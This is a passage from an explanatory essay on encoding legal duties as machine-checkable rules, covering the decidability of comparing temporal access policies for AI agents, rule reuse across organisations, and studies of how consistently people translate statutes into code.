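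A nondeterministic machine may be in several states at once, like Sapien when it can't yet tell which job an inbox search belongs to. Tracking the possibilities during one run takes little compute. Comparing two such machines is harder, because a machine with 20 states can be in up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of them. The comparison is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as coNP-complete problems and probably harder. Even the shortest sequence that separates the two machines can be exponentially long, so confirming a difference may take a long time.

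A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Questions such as equivalence become undecidable for machines with variables once they have two counters that can rise and fall without limit and can be tested for zero, because such a machine can imitate any computer program. Restrictions can make equivalence decidable again. For example, a program can always decide it for deterministic machines that only check whether stored values are equal, as the two-person rule does with names. Tiffany and colleagues deliberately gave up a restriction of this kind. Sapien's predicates are ordinary Python functions, which can test almost anything, but Sapien evaluates them only while the agent is running.

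First-order temporal logic can express rules about an unlimited number of people, payments and moments, such as "every sale followed an approval for the same number of shares". To check whether two rules about finite logs are equivalent, a program could try longer and longer logs until it found one on which the rules differed, but it would never stop if they were equivalent.

### What Dogwood gave up

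Dogwood is the clearest commercial example of this trade-off. InfoQ reports that AWS made it a separate language instead of extending Cedar because Cedar's automated analysis does not support temporal conditions. Evaluation can also slow down as the event log grows.

First-order temporal logic is undecidable, but that alone doesn't show that AWS had no choice, because Dogwood uses a subset of the logic, and a subset can be easier to analyse. The limits in AgentCore don't obviously make the analysis easy, though, because any number of events can happen within the 24-hour window.

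A company that uses Dogwood can recover some of the analysis by checking a simplified copy of its policy. To make the copy, it deletes the temporal conditions from the permit rules and removes every forbid rule that has one. The result is an ordinary Cedar policy that permits everything the full policy permits, and possibly more. If a solver proves that the copy never lets anyone but the owner view a resource, the same is true of the full policy. This method can't show that a $5,000 cap works, because the copy doesn't include the cap.

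Another option is to treat each temporal condition as an unknown yes-or-no fact. This preserves more of the policy but produces false alarms. Suppose the company reduces how long an approval stays valid from two hours to one. To check that the new policy is no looser, the solver searches for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refused. It would report a sale with an approval in the last hour but none in the last two hours, which is impossible.

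A solver could also examine every history up to a fixed length. But an agent that sends payments of 900 euros passes 10,000 euros only with the twelfth, so a search limited to ten events would miss the problem.

NVIDIA faces the same choice, because two of Raman's reasons for adopting Cedar conflict. If NVIDIA handles rules about time the way Dogwood does, it will lose automatic comparison for all of them.

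AWS may be gradually returning to this with Greenlight, if Greenlight searches possible orders of tool calls as Dickson described. Millward (2026) adds in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. Greenlight's value for Dogwood users will depend on which temporal conditions it can handle.

### Proving things about stateful rules

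Tether is the best evidence that rules about history can be formally analysed. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy, for every starting state and histories of any length. One property is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's context (the information it has read so far).

State explosion would rule out checking this case by case. Tether's policy uses four levels of confidentiality and two of trustworthiness, so a file can have eight labels, and ten files can have 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 combinations. The proof avoids them by induction:

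1. At the start, the context contains nothing secret.
2. Tether recognises 11 kinds of action, and only two of them, reading a resource and receiving data from the network, add anything to the context.
3. The policy refuses both if the source is secret.
4. So if the context contains nothing secret before an allowed action, it contains nothing secret afterwards.

The argument doesn't depend on the number of files. A language model writes the formal proof, and the proof checker Lean accepts it only if every step is valid, so the model's mistakes can't produce a false guarantee. If the model finds no proof, it looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the property. It may run out of time before finding either.

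The undecidability theorem rules out a single program that can settle every policy, but a company needs answers only about its own policies, which weakens the usual argument from undecidability. Those answers become easier to get as models get better at writing proofs.

Tether's proofs also require a narrower language, which can't express Dogwood's $5,000 cap. Sistla and colleagues mention counts and rate limits only as a possible extension. In their own comparison, Dogwood has no proofs about whole histories, while Cedar and OpenShell can check only single actions.

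*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) verifies the engine instead of a particular policy. Its rules can look back at earlier events, much as Dogwood's "formerly" and "since" do. The paper proves in Lean that, for every policy and every history, the engine allows a call only if the rules' formal definition does. The engine also refuses any call if a relevant fact is missing or malformed, which avoids the bug in the first Cedar version of Article 14(5), where a missing name disabled the forbid rule.

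Encoding the policies for three customer-service settings in τ²-bench, a test for agents, took 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean. Without the engine, five small and medium-sized Qwen models carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and with it they carried out none. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the engine explained its refusals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

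A correct engine can still enforce an unsuitable policy. In a second test, the engine enforced without error a policy that let agents read but not write. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but the agents also completed only 12.5% of their legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%.

Because the policies are Lean programs, Lean can also search for a permitted alternative to a refused call. If an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and asks to spend 70 more, Lean can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it, provided the task permits a smaller amount. This worked for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by the values in a call, typically in two milliseconds.

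*VIGIL* (2026) also has temporal rules, but it limits the problem in another way. Its solver checks only whether the run that has happened breaks a rule, and if so, the output identifies the offending call. Checking one finite run is far easier than checking all possible runs, but it doesn't show in advance what the policy would permit.

### What evidence would settle the choice

A sensible default is to write each rule in the weakest format that can express it, rather than choose one format for the whole system. For example, a company can keep its ownership rules in Cedar, where a solver can check them, and use temporal conditions only for caps and approvals. The more of its rules depend on history, the more solver checking it gives up.

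Sankar and colleagues provide a rough figure for how many rule violations depend on earlier events. Their engine stopped 1,702 calls in the customer-service tests, and 411 of those lacked a required earlier step or came in the wrong order. However, 164 of the 411 broke only two rules that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Excluding those leaves 247 of 1,538 calls, or about 16%. Another 338 calls tried to change something without the customer's confirmation. The researchers count these as failures of authorisation, but a confirmation is also an earlier event, so the true share could be well above 16%. A similar count for legal duties would be more useful, since customer-service policies may involve more fixed sequences of steps than most statutes.

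It would also help to know how often proofs about stateful policies succeed. Sistla and colleagues kept revising the policy until all seven properties held, so Tether's seven out of seven is not a success rate. A fairer test would use policies written by other people and properties chosen in advance, and count how many properties were proved, disproved by a counterexample or left unresolved.

The most direct test would have two teams encode the same duties, one in stateless rules with application code supplying the history, the other in temporal rules. Researchers would then plant comparable mistakes in both versions and measure how many each team caught before the system ran. Defenders of stateless rules should expect their team to catch more, because solvers can check its policies. It could still catch fewer if most of the mistakes that matter are in the code that summarises the history.

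## Whether a rule written once can be reused

Encoding law is slow, as the Catala team's sessions with tax lawyers showed. The expense would matter less if one encoding could serve everyone who has to follow the same law. How well that works depends on what people try to share:

- The vocabulary names and defines the facts, for example what counts as a "confirmation".
- The rule combines those facts into a decision.
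- The engine evaluates the rule.
- The test cases pair sets of facts with the decisions they should produce.

The engine that runs the rules is the easiest part to share. OpenFisca, written for French taxes and benefits, has also run rules from New Zealand and New South Wales, but programmers there had to write those rules themselves. A rule is harder to reuse because the facts it depends on may be missing, or mean something else, in another place.

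### Moving a rule to another company, country or law

The decision tree for Article 14(5) gives the same answers at any organization in the EU, but the order of its questions may not suit them all. The first question in the archive's tree is whether an action is based on a biometric match, because most of the archive's actions aren't. A police unit that only matches faces would answer "yes" every time. It would rather start with whether national law waives the two-person check, since a "yes" there settles all its cases. To move that question to the front, the encoder has to rebuild the branches around it. An amendment can cause similar work, because a new exception may belong in several branches.

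A Boolean expression has no order to change, so "(not *B*) or (*L* and *D*) or *T*" works in all 27 member states, even though *D*, which records whether the law waives the check, is true in some and may be false in others. However, each letter must keep its meaning. A bank might copy the expression but connect *B* to its own fact "biometric match", which is true whenever a customer unlocks an account with her face. Article 14(5) doesn't cover such identity checks, but the bank's engine would require two reviewers for every such login, and the error wouldn't be visible in the expression.

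A state machine can be reused only where the software records the same events. If a newspaper's software records only that a photo's status changed to "verified", without naming anyone, the machine for the two-person rule never leaves the None state and rejects every caption. The newspaper would have to change its software before it could use the rule. When the law changes, the encoder also has to decide what happens to machines that are already running. If an amendment required three reviewers, its transitional provisions would determine whether an identification that reached Two the day before needed another confirmation.

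### A two-person rule with new tool names

The draft specification for Microsoft's engine shows how a copied rule can fail without anyone noticing. Each rule in that format has only one test, so the archive needs two rules for its two-person check:

| Priority | Test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | "distinct_reviewers" is at least 2 | Allow |
| 100 | "tool_name" equals "publish_caption" | Deny |

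The default is "allow", so that the agent can use its other tools. The archive's software calculates "distinct_reviewers" from the log and counts Anna once, however often she confirms. At 10:10 the count is 1, so the second rule matches instead of the first, and the engine blocks the caption. At 10:15 Ben has confirmed too, so the first rule matches and allows the caption.

A newspaper now copies both rules for its own agent. Its publishing tool has the name "post_story", and its software supplies the number of reviewers as "approver_count". Since a test on a missing fact is false in this engine, the result depends on which names the newspaper remembers to change:

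| What the newspaper renames | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allow | Allow |
| Only the reviewer count | Allow | Allow |
| Only the tool | Refuse | Refuse |
| Both | Refuse | Allow |

Staff would probably notice the error in the third row within a day, because they could no longer publish anything. The errors in the first two rows are more dangerous, since stories go out as usual and the log shows an "allow" for each. If the newspaper copied the archive's test cases unchanged, the copied rules would pass every test and still ignore the newspaper's tool, because the tests contain the archive's tool name. The newspaper has to rewrite the tests with calls its own agent makes.

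Even with the right names, the copied rules can interfere with existing ones. Suppose the newspaper has a rule with priority 150 that denies publication of embargoed stories. Once two reviewers have confirmed a match, the copied rule with priority 200 matches first, and the engine allows the embargoed story. Microsoft's draft also has a setting in which any "deny" wins, but then the copied "deny" would block every story, even after two confirmations. Cedar avoids this problem because a copied forbid rule can only add restrictions.

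A safer design puts a translation table between the agent and the rule. The rule refers to a general action, "publish", and each company lists which of its tools perform that action. If the default is to deny, a tool missing from the list can't publish anything. But somebody still has to check that terms mean the same thing in both systems. An "approver" at the newspaper, for example, may be an editor who approved the headline and never looked at the face. Software can detect a missing name, but only a person who knows both systems is likely to notice a difference in meaning.

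In Microsoft's draft, a policy file in a top-level folder also applies to the folders below it, and a lower file can't replace a "deny" rule with an "allow" rule of the same name. But the engine takes the default action from the lowest file, and uses "allow" if that file doesn't set one. So if a company's main policy refuses everything by default, that refusal would stop applying wherever a team added a file without a default action.

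The draft covers reuse of the engine more carefully. It requires versions in five programming languages to follow the same specification, and it gives examples with the expected decisions. But it allows each version to compare text with a number differently. If the newspaper's software supplied the reviewer count as the text "2", the same rule could allow a story in one version and refuse it in another.

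### Shared vocabularies: ODRL and the Data Privacy Vocabulary

A shared set of names would remove the need for a translation table. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard since 2018, provides common terms for permissions, prohibitions and duties. For example, an ODRL policy can let a newspaper reproduce a photo up to five times if it credits the photographer.

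ODRL has no term for biometric identification, so users have to define one in a "profile", an extension for a particular field. People do reuse the language. The news industry has a profile for rights to photos and articles, and software for European data-sharing networks attaches ODRL policies to datasets. But an engine that doesn't support a policy's profile has to stop processing the policy. That is safer than treating an unknown fact as false, but it means a policy can be reused only in systems that support its profile.

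The Data Privacy Vocabulary, maintained by a community group at the same consortium, defines terms for concepts in data protection law, such as purposes, legal bases and kinds of personal data. Its extensions cover AI techniques and risks, as well as the roles and risk classes in the EU AI Act. Users must decide for themselves whether a term applies, so two companies can use the same term for a high-risk system and still disagree about whether a particular product is one.

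### DAPRECO and the attempts to reuse it

Sharing the rules themselves is more ambitious. *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020) describes 966 formulas that represent the GDPR: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules, which define when one thing counts as another. Robaldo wrote them in about four months and published them for others to build on.

Every obligation and permission has a constitutive rule recording that somebody holds it, which would account for 347 of the 619 constitutive rules. Other rules can then refer to the duty itself. For instance, under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, a company that has to erase data it made public must also inform other companies processing the data.

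The design allows for national differences. Under the GDPR, children can consent to the use of their data by online services from the age of 16, and member states may lower this to as low as 13. DAPRECO's main rule refers to "the minimum age", and a separate rule sets that age at 16 unless an exception applies. For a country with a lower age, an encoder adds one rule stating it. Robaldo and colleagues illustrate this with an invented age of 14 for France, which actually chose 15. As printed, the French rule doesn't mark the case as an exception, so an engine would derive both 14 and 16 as the minimum age.

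DAPRECO can also link the GDPR to other vocabularies, but matching two vocabularies can require a legal judgement. An international security standard for cloud services requires a company to report unauthorised access to personal data "promptly", while the GDPR requires it to report data breaches "without undue delay". If every unauthorised access counts as a breach, a company that follows the standard also meets the GDPR duty. Robaldo and colleagues imagine three courts that disagree about whether it does count. An Italian court says yes, a Spanish court also requires a breach of security, and a French court makes an exception for security tests. DAPRECO can store all three readings and mark them as incompatible, but a user has to choose one before the engine can decide a case.

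People who tried to reuse the formulas ran into more basic problems. For a bachelor's thesis, *Facilitation of GDPR Compliance and Automation of Enforcement*, Frank (2023) wrote a program to convert them into SHACL, a standard language for checking structured data. Several web addresses that should have defined the vocabulary didn't work, and one had apparently never existed. Frank also had to sort the predicates by hand into those that describe something and those that calculate something.

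The thesis also found a legal mistake in DAPRECO. The GDPR exempts some organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they process data, but DAPRECO applied the limit to the people whose data the organisation holds. A firm with 20 employees and 10,000 customers would therefore wrongly lose the exemption. The formula also didn't count those people, because it compared a single person with the number 250. Frank could check the syntax of the converted rules but not whether they gave the right legal results.

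Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, converted all 966 formulas into metric first-order temporal logic, the logic behind Dogwood's operators. They found no documentation of the vocabulary either and had to infer each predicate's meaning from its use in the formulas. They then examined Article 7(1), which says that a company relying on consent must be able to prove it. Legal experts had already reviewed this rule, but as encoded, the duty applied only if the person consented at the same moment as the company processed the data. If Alice consented on Monday and the company used her data on Tuesday, it would not have needed proof.

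Hublet and colleagues corrected the formula to cover consent given earlier. They then used a software tool to confirm that an engine could enforce it by blocking any processing for which the company can't show consent. They found many other problems in the seven articles they examined, including unclear predicates and mistakes about time. They think the experts missed the consent error partly because nobody had documented the vocabulary and evaluated it together with the rule. Their study had no legal experts, so the corrected formula needs a legal review too.

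Wiles reused DAPRECO's logic in a different programming language, but not its rules about the GDPR. These attempts suggest that a published encoding can save people from writing a first draft, but they still have to check every rule against the law. Converting the formulas automatically was useful mainly because it exposed mistakes in them.

### OSCAL's slow adoption

DAPRECO was a research project, so its limited reuse might only reflect a lack of money and official support. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) had both. NIST, the US standards agency, developed it to replace paper-based security documentation with files that software can read. OSCAL standardises facts more than decisions. A file can record how a cloud provider encrypts its data, but somebody still has to judge whether the encryption is good enough.

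OSCAL's main intended user was FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) dates the first full version to 2021 and the first submissions to 2022. In 2025, FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorisations under its established procedure, Rev5, but none of the submissions used OSCAL. None of the formal participants in the first pilot of a newer procedure used OSCAL either, although the pilot required machine-readable material. FedRAMP says industry is usually quick to adopt anything that reduces cost, complexity and risk. It also describes a chicken-and-egg problem, since agencies had no files to read until providers produced them.

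In early 2026, FedRAMP proposed to require machine-readable files for Rev5 from 30 September. Providers could use OSCAL or any public format that at least five certified providers agreed to maintain, and those that still hadn't complied a year later would lose their certification. Most comments expressed deep concern about the complexity, and nearly all asked for more time. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) limits the full requirement to the highest security class and postpones it to May 2027 for new applicants and November 2027 for existing providers. New applicants will face the full requirement for about six weeks at most, because FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) ends new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

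OSCAL does have some users. NIST describes "growing global adoption", and MeriTalk reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs was the first federal agency to submit a security plan in the format. FedRAMP's *agency use* (2026), a preview of the new rules, requires agencies' tools to read and write both OSCAL and JSON, a general-purpose data format. The final rules require providers to supply JSON files that fit FedRAMP's own templates (FedRAMP, 2026). OSCAL's experience suggests that a free, official vocabulary is not enough for wide adoption if each company has to pay for the conversion and others get most of the benefit.

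### The case for one official encoding

Supporters of "rules as code" want governments to translate laws into code. Every bank, employer and software company that automates a law writes its own version, and the versions may disagree. In *Cracking the Code* (2020), a paper for the OECD, James Mohun and Alex Roberts argued that governments should publish an official version that machines can use. If officials drafted the text and the code together, they could also find gaps in a law before it took effect. Frank reached a similar position after working with DAPRECO and wants legislatures to publish formal versions of their own laws.

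New Zealand tried the method in 2018, when a team of policy staff, legal drafters and programmers turned parts of its laws on employees' holidays and local property tax rebates into diagrams and code. In 2020, New South Wales published its community gaming regulation as code and used the code for an online questionnaire that helps charities and clubs find out which rules apply to their raffles. Both projects produced working software, but the code remained an aid to applying the law and did not replace the enacted text.

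FedRAMP has gone further with the rules it published in June 2026, which become mandatory for everyone in the programme on 1 January 2027. It calls a JSON file the "source of truth" and its website a human-readable reference. According to FedRAMP's *Source Data*, software generates the website's rules from that file, and AI agents should read the file instead of the web pages.

FedRAMP's machine-readable version is official, but its rules are still English sentences, accompanied by identifiers, defined terms and dates of changes. A program can look up the current wording of a rule or check that a provider's file has the required structure, but it can't determine from the sentence alone whether the provider complies. FedRAMP's file contains the text of the rules, so there is little risk of code contradicting that text.

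### Which version prevails

The problem is serious for code that makes decisions. Suppose the EU published an official encoding of Article 14(5) that mistakenly counted log entries instead of people. If the archive used it, the caption would be published at 10:10 because Anna had confirmed the match twice.

If the statute prevails, the archive has broken the law by following the government's own code. The legislature could protect anyone who relied on the code in good faith, but then a politician whom the archive had misidentified would suffer for the government's mistake. If the code prevails, Anna alone can satisfy a rule that legislators wrote for two people, and anyone who can't read code can't find out what the law requires.

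EU law already deals with a similar problem. Its regulations exist in 24 equally authentic languages. When two versions differ, the courts consider the purpose and general scheme of the law. A court could treat the code as one more version and would probably conclude that the second confirmation must come from a second person. But engines across the EU would keep accepting Anna's two confirmations until someone brought a case.

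*Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021), by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, concludes that an encoding is an interpretation of the law and should not have the status of legislation. This keeps the final word with the courts, but an official interpretation could still be hard to challenge in practice. When two companies write their own encodings, different results may show that the law is unclear, whereas companies that both use the government's code will get the same result even when it is wrong.

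An official encoding also has to change whenever a court or legislature changes the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software check each of an agent's acts against the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. A government would then have to update its code after every relevant judgment and keep the old versions, so that auditors could check the agent's earlier acts against the law in force at the time.

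Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by publishing test cases instead of a complete encoding. In one case, the same person might confirm a match twice, and the correct result would be for the engine to refuse. Companies could translate the cases into their own tool names and run them against a decision tree, a Boolean expression or a state machine. Mlang's developers used the French tax administration's official tests in a similar way, to check a new compiler. A list of cases would leave gaps, and each expected answer would still be somebody's interpretation. But legislators could read the cases without learning to program, and a court could reject one answer without affecting the others.

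## How faithfully people translate legal text

If an encoder misreads a law, everyone who reuses the encoding repeats the mistake. One way to check for misreadings is to have several competent people encode the same text and compare their rules. Researchers have done this with copyright, bankruptcy and speeding law, and the results differed widely each time.

*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift among encoders from seeing their work as largely literal translation towards strategies that treat it as interpretation.

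### The steps of an encoding

An encoder has to make choices at every step, even for a text as short as Article 14(5):

1. Choose the provisions. Recital 73 explains who the two reviewers may be, but recitals are not binding, so the encoder has to decide whether to use it.
2. Resolve the cross-references. The paragraph applies to systems listed in Annex III, so an encoder who doesn't open the annex may miss that it leaves out identity checks.
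3. Fix the definitions. Article 3 defines "deployer" and excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.
4. Settle what "and" and "or" join. The two people need "competence, training and authority". Presumably each needs all three, but the words could also mean that the pair must have them between them.
5. Find the exceptions, including those in other articles. Article 2 takes military systems out of the Act altogether.
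6. Name the facts. "Number of confirmations" and "number of people who confirmed" sound alike but give different answers when Anna confirms twice.
7. Test the result on invented cases whose correct answers a lawyer has written down.

The fourth step causes trouble because English has no brackets to show how conditions are grouped. Suppose the archive adopts a house rule: "The agent may publish a caption if an editor has approved it and a lawyer has reviewed it or the person shown has consented." If *E* is the editor's approval, *R* the lawyer's review and *C* the person's consent, the rule could mean "(*E* and *R*) or *C*", so that consent is enough by itself, or "*E* and (*R* or *C*)", so that an editor always has to approve.

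| *E* | *R* | *C* | (*E* and *R*) or *C* | *E* and (*R* or *C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | **Allow** | **Refuse** |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Yes | **Allow** | **Refuse** |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | Yes | No | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |

The readings differ in two rows, where the person has consented but no editor has approved. Outcome equivalence is the share of test cases on which two encodings give the same decision. Here it is 75% if each row counts once, but it would be lower if the archive mostly handled people who had consented. Most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", so a programmer who copies the sentence without brackets gets the first reading without choosing it.

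Lawyers call this syntactic ambiguity, because the doubt comes from the structure of the sentence rather than a vague word. Article 14(5) is mildly ambiguous in this way. The exception lists "law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum" and adds the condition that the law considers the check disproportionate. The condition could apply to all four uses or only to asylum. The comma before it favours the first reading, which is why the Boolean version joined *L* and *D* with "and".

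### Three encoders and one copyright act

In late 2020, Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley measured how closely people agree when they encode law. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together, encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip, a language for defeasible rules about duties and permissions. In the first week, each worked alone on four sections that let people use a work without permission for purposes such as research, parody or news reporting. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on a list of basic predicates, then separately encoded three other sections.

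The researchers measured the similarity between two encoders' work by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number they wrote. If one encoder wrote 10 predicates, another wrote 20 and they had 3 in common, their similarity was 3/15, or 20%. The researchers calculated this for the files as submitted and again after standardising capitals and tenses, removing words like "the" and repairing rules that would not run.

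| Average similarity | Week 1, no meeting | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Predicates, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The meeting probably helped, but the two weeks covered different sections and only three people took part. Much of the disagreement in the first week was about names, since tidying alone raised the similarity of predicates from about 4% to 40% without changing anyone's reading of the law.

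The measure also compares the text of the rules, not the decisions they produce. One encoder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, while another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The two versions share no rules but give the same outcome in every case. Two long encodings that differ in a single "and" could score far higher and still decide many cases differently. The figures therefore do not show how often the three assistants would have given a copyright owner different answers. Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025) ran a later experiment of this kind, reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, and knew of no other that had compared different encoders' versions of the same law.

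Some differences did concern the law. Section 40 allows fair dealing for "research or study". One assistant made this a single predicate, and another separated the two purposes, as an Australian court had done. The section also lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether a use is fair. One of the three assistants encoded these as ordinary facts and left out the duty to consider them.

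### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy statute

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, checked whether encodings were correct. They gave 15 teams an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to turn it into a web tool that asks people about their debts. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a law student with legal work experience.

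Bankruptcy normally cancels a person's debts, but the extract lists three kinds that survive: debts from fraud, family support such as alimony, and certain student debts, unless repaying those student debts would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt needs a separate assessment, but they use two competing tests for "undue hardship". Most apply the stricter *Brunner* test, which requires the debtor to prove three points. The rest consider all the circumstances.

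| What the tools did | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice on the three kinds of debt** | | |
| Correct and complete | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or incomplete | 8 | 5 |
| **Treatment of "undue hardship"** | | |
| Ignored it and treated all student debt as surviving | 1 | 0 |
| Left the user to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Took a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
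| Applied a stricter version of the courts' tests | 0 | 5 |
| Referred the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Only two of the 15 tools got the three kinds of debt right. A common fault was stopping too early. For a user who owed both child support and student debt, some tools ended after showing that bankruptcy would not cancel the child support, so the user never learned that it might cancel the student debt. Schnitzer and colleagues, whose team included legal, regulatory and AI experts, avoided this mistake in their decision tree for the AI Act.

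Other errors came from misreading the statute. Several teams of computer scientists concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling as a student. One pair thought this "doesn't seem right" but followed their reading of the text. The computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes on legal research, compared with 31 for the law students. The computer scientists also searched for single words, so someone who looked up "dependents" found the tax law definition and did not realise that bankruptcy law has its own. Lawsky argues in *Computational Law and Epistemic Trespassing* that understanding tax statutes similarly takes more than a general ability to read texts.

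The law students knew where to find the relevant law, and all of them recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. But they wanted conditions that a computer could test, which led them to choose harsher ones. Many replaced the *Brunner* test's "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, then about $30,000 for a household of four. A family of four with an income of $34,000 would fail that condition, although courts have cancelled the student debts of people who were not living in poverty.

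Although the tools were faulty, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, while none of the six law students were.

The participants were students working for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues compare the conditions to a legal hackathon or a small nonprofit. A tax software company that has corrected its product for decades should do much better. The study is also too small to measure how much a lawyer helps, with one success in six teams against one in nine, but it does show that having a lawyer on the team doesn't guarantee success.

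### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit looks far easier to encode than a bankruptcy statute. To test this, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to each write a program that detects speeding violations and issues mock tickets (*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, 2013). Each programmer received the speed readings from an hour-long car commute and the speed limits on the route.

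The programmers were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", while another received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of speeding tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. In an invented example where the limit is 55 miles per hour and a sensor records 54, 56, 57, 54, 56, 62, 58 and 54 in successive seconds, that range would be zero to five tickets.

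| The programmer's rule | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 5 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| One for each reading more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| One for each reading more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

All four programs compare the same speeds with the same limit. The first two differ on what counts as one offence, which matters little when an officer takes a single measurement with a speed gun. The other two add a tolerance, as police officers usually do. A tolerance makes sense because hills pushed the test car over the limit even when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit.

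Students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who wanted a secret exemption for herself.

If an encoder adds the tolerance, the program changes the written law, but leaving it out makes enforcement much harsher than drivers are used to. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators wrote many such laws assuming officials would be lenient, so a program that enforces every violation does something the legislators never planned for. Red-light cameras often include a similar tolerance, a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

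### Road rules for automated cars

Automated cars are the closest AI comparison. An automated car has to choose a lawful manoeuvre in advance, whereas a ticketing program checks a drive after it has ended. Road rules seldom contain the numbers the car needs to make that choice.

German law says that drivers must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. Albert Rizaldi and colleagues formalised such rules in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017). They first wrote the rules with abstract predicates such as "keeps a safe distance", then defined each predicate in terms of position, speed and acceleration, using a proof checker to verify this second step.

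In a simplified version, suppose a car drives at speed *v* behind another at the same speed. The car behind reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at a rate *a*, and the car in front brakes at a rate *b* that is at least as high. The smallest safe gap is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) − *v*²/(2*b*)

At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Reaction time | Braking, car behind | Braking, car in front | Safe gap |
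|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 9 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 41 m |

The rule on distance does not specify any of these values. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres of half their speedometer reading, which is 54 metres here, so a car with fast reactions could meet the first standard while following closely enough to alarm other drivers.

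People who translate traffic rules into logic also have to add exceptions that drivers take for granted. If another car cuts in, the gap is too small through no fault of the car behind. When Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues wrote German motorway rules in temporal logic in 2020, they therefore gave the car behind a set time to restore the distance.

*On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (Henry Prakken, 2017) examines Dutch road law and finds most of the features that have long made legal reasoning hard to model, including exceptions, conflicting rules, vague terms and a need for common sense. The conflicts are the easiest to handle because Dutch law sets which rules take priority. A police officer's directions override traffic lights and signs, and signs override the general rules, so someone encoding the rules can copy this ranking into a defeasible logic.

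Vague terms and common sense are harder to encode. Dutch law forbids anyone to behave in a way that endangers or hinders other traffic, and no list of manoeuvres could cover everything this bans. Suppose a lorry has broken down beside a solid white line. A sensible driver checks the road and crosses the line to get past, but a car programmed never to cross it waits behind the lorry and hinders the traffic behind. Engineers can add an exception for broken-down lorries, but then they need others for fallen trees and ambulances.

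### Whether disagreement exposes ambiguity in the law

Supporters of encoding see some value in these disagreements. If two careful encoders produce different rules, the law may have been unclear, and it is better to find that out before a court case than during one. The speeding experiment supports this view. A limit designed for single measurements leaves open how many offences a long stretch of speeding contains, and whoever writes the program has to decide.

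The bankruptcy study does not fit this explanation well. Thirteen of the 15 tools failed on the separate treatment of debts, even though the courts agree on that point. None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous.

A single encoding can therefore hide an ambiguity instead of revealing it, because the finished program contains only one reading. To reveal it, someone who has not seen the first encoding has to write a second. Software can then list the cases where the two differ, as a solver does for an old and a new access policy. For the archive's house rule, the list would consist of captions with consent but no editor's approval. A lawyer could sort the differences into mistakes and open questions.

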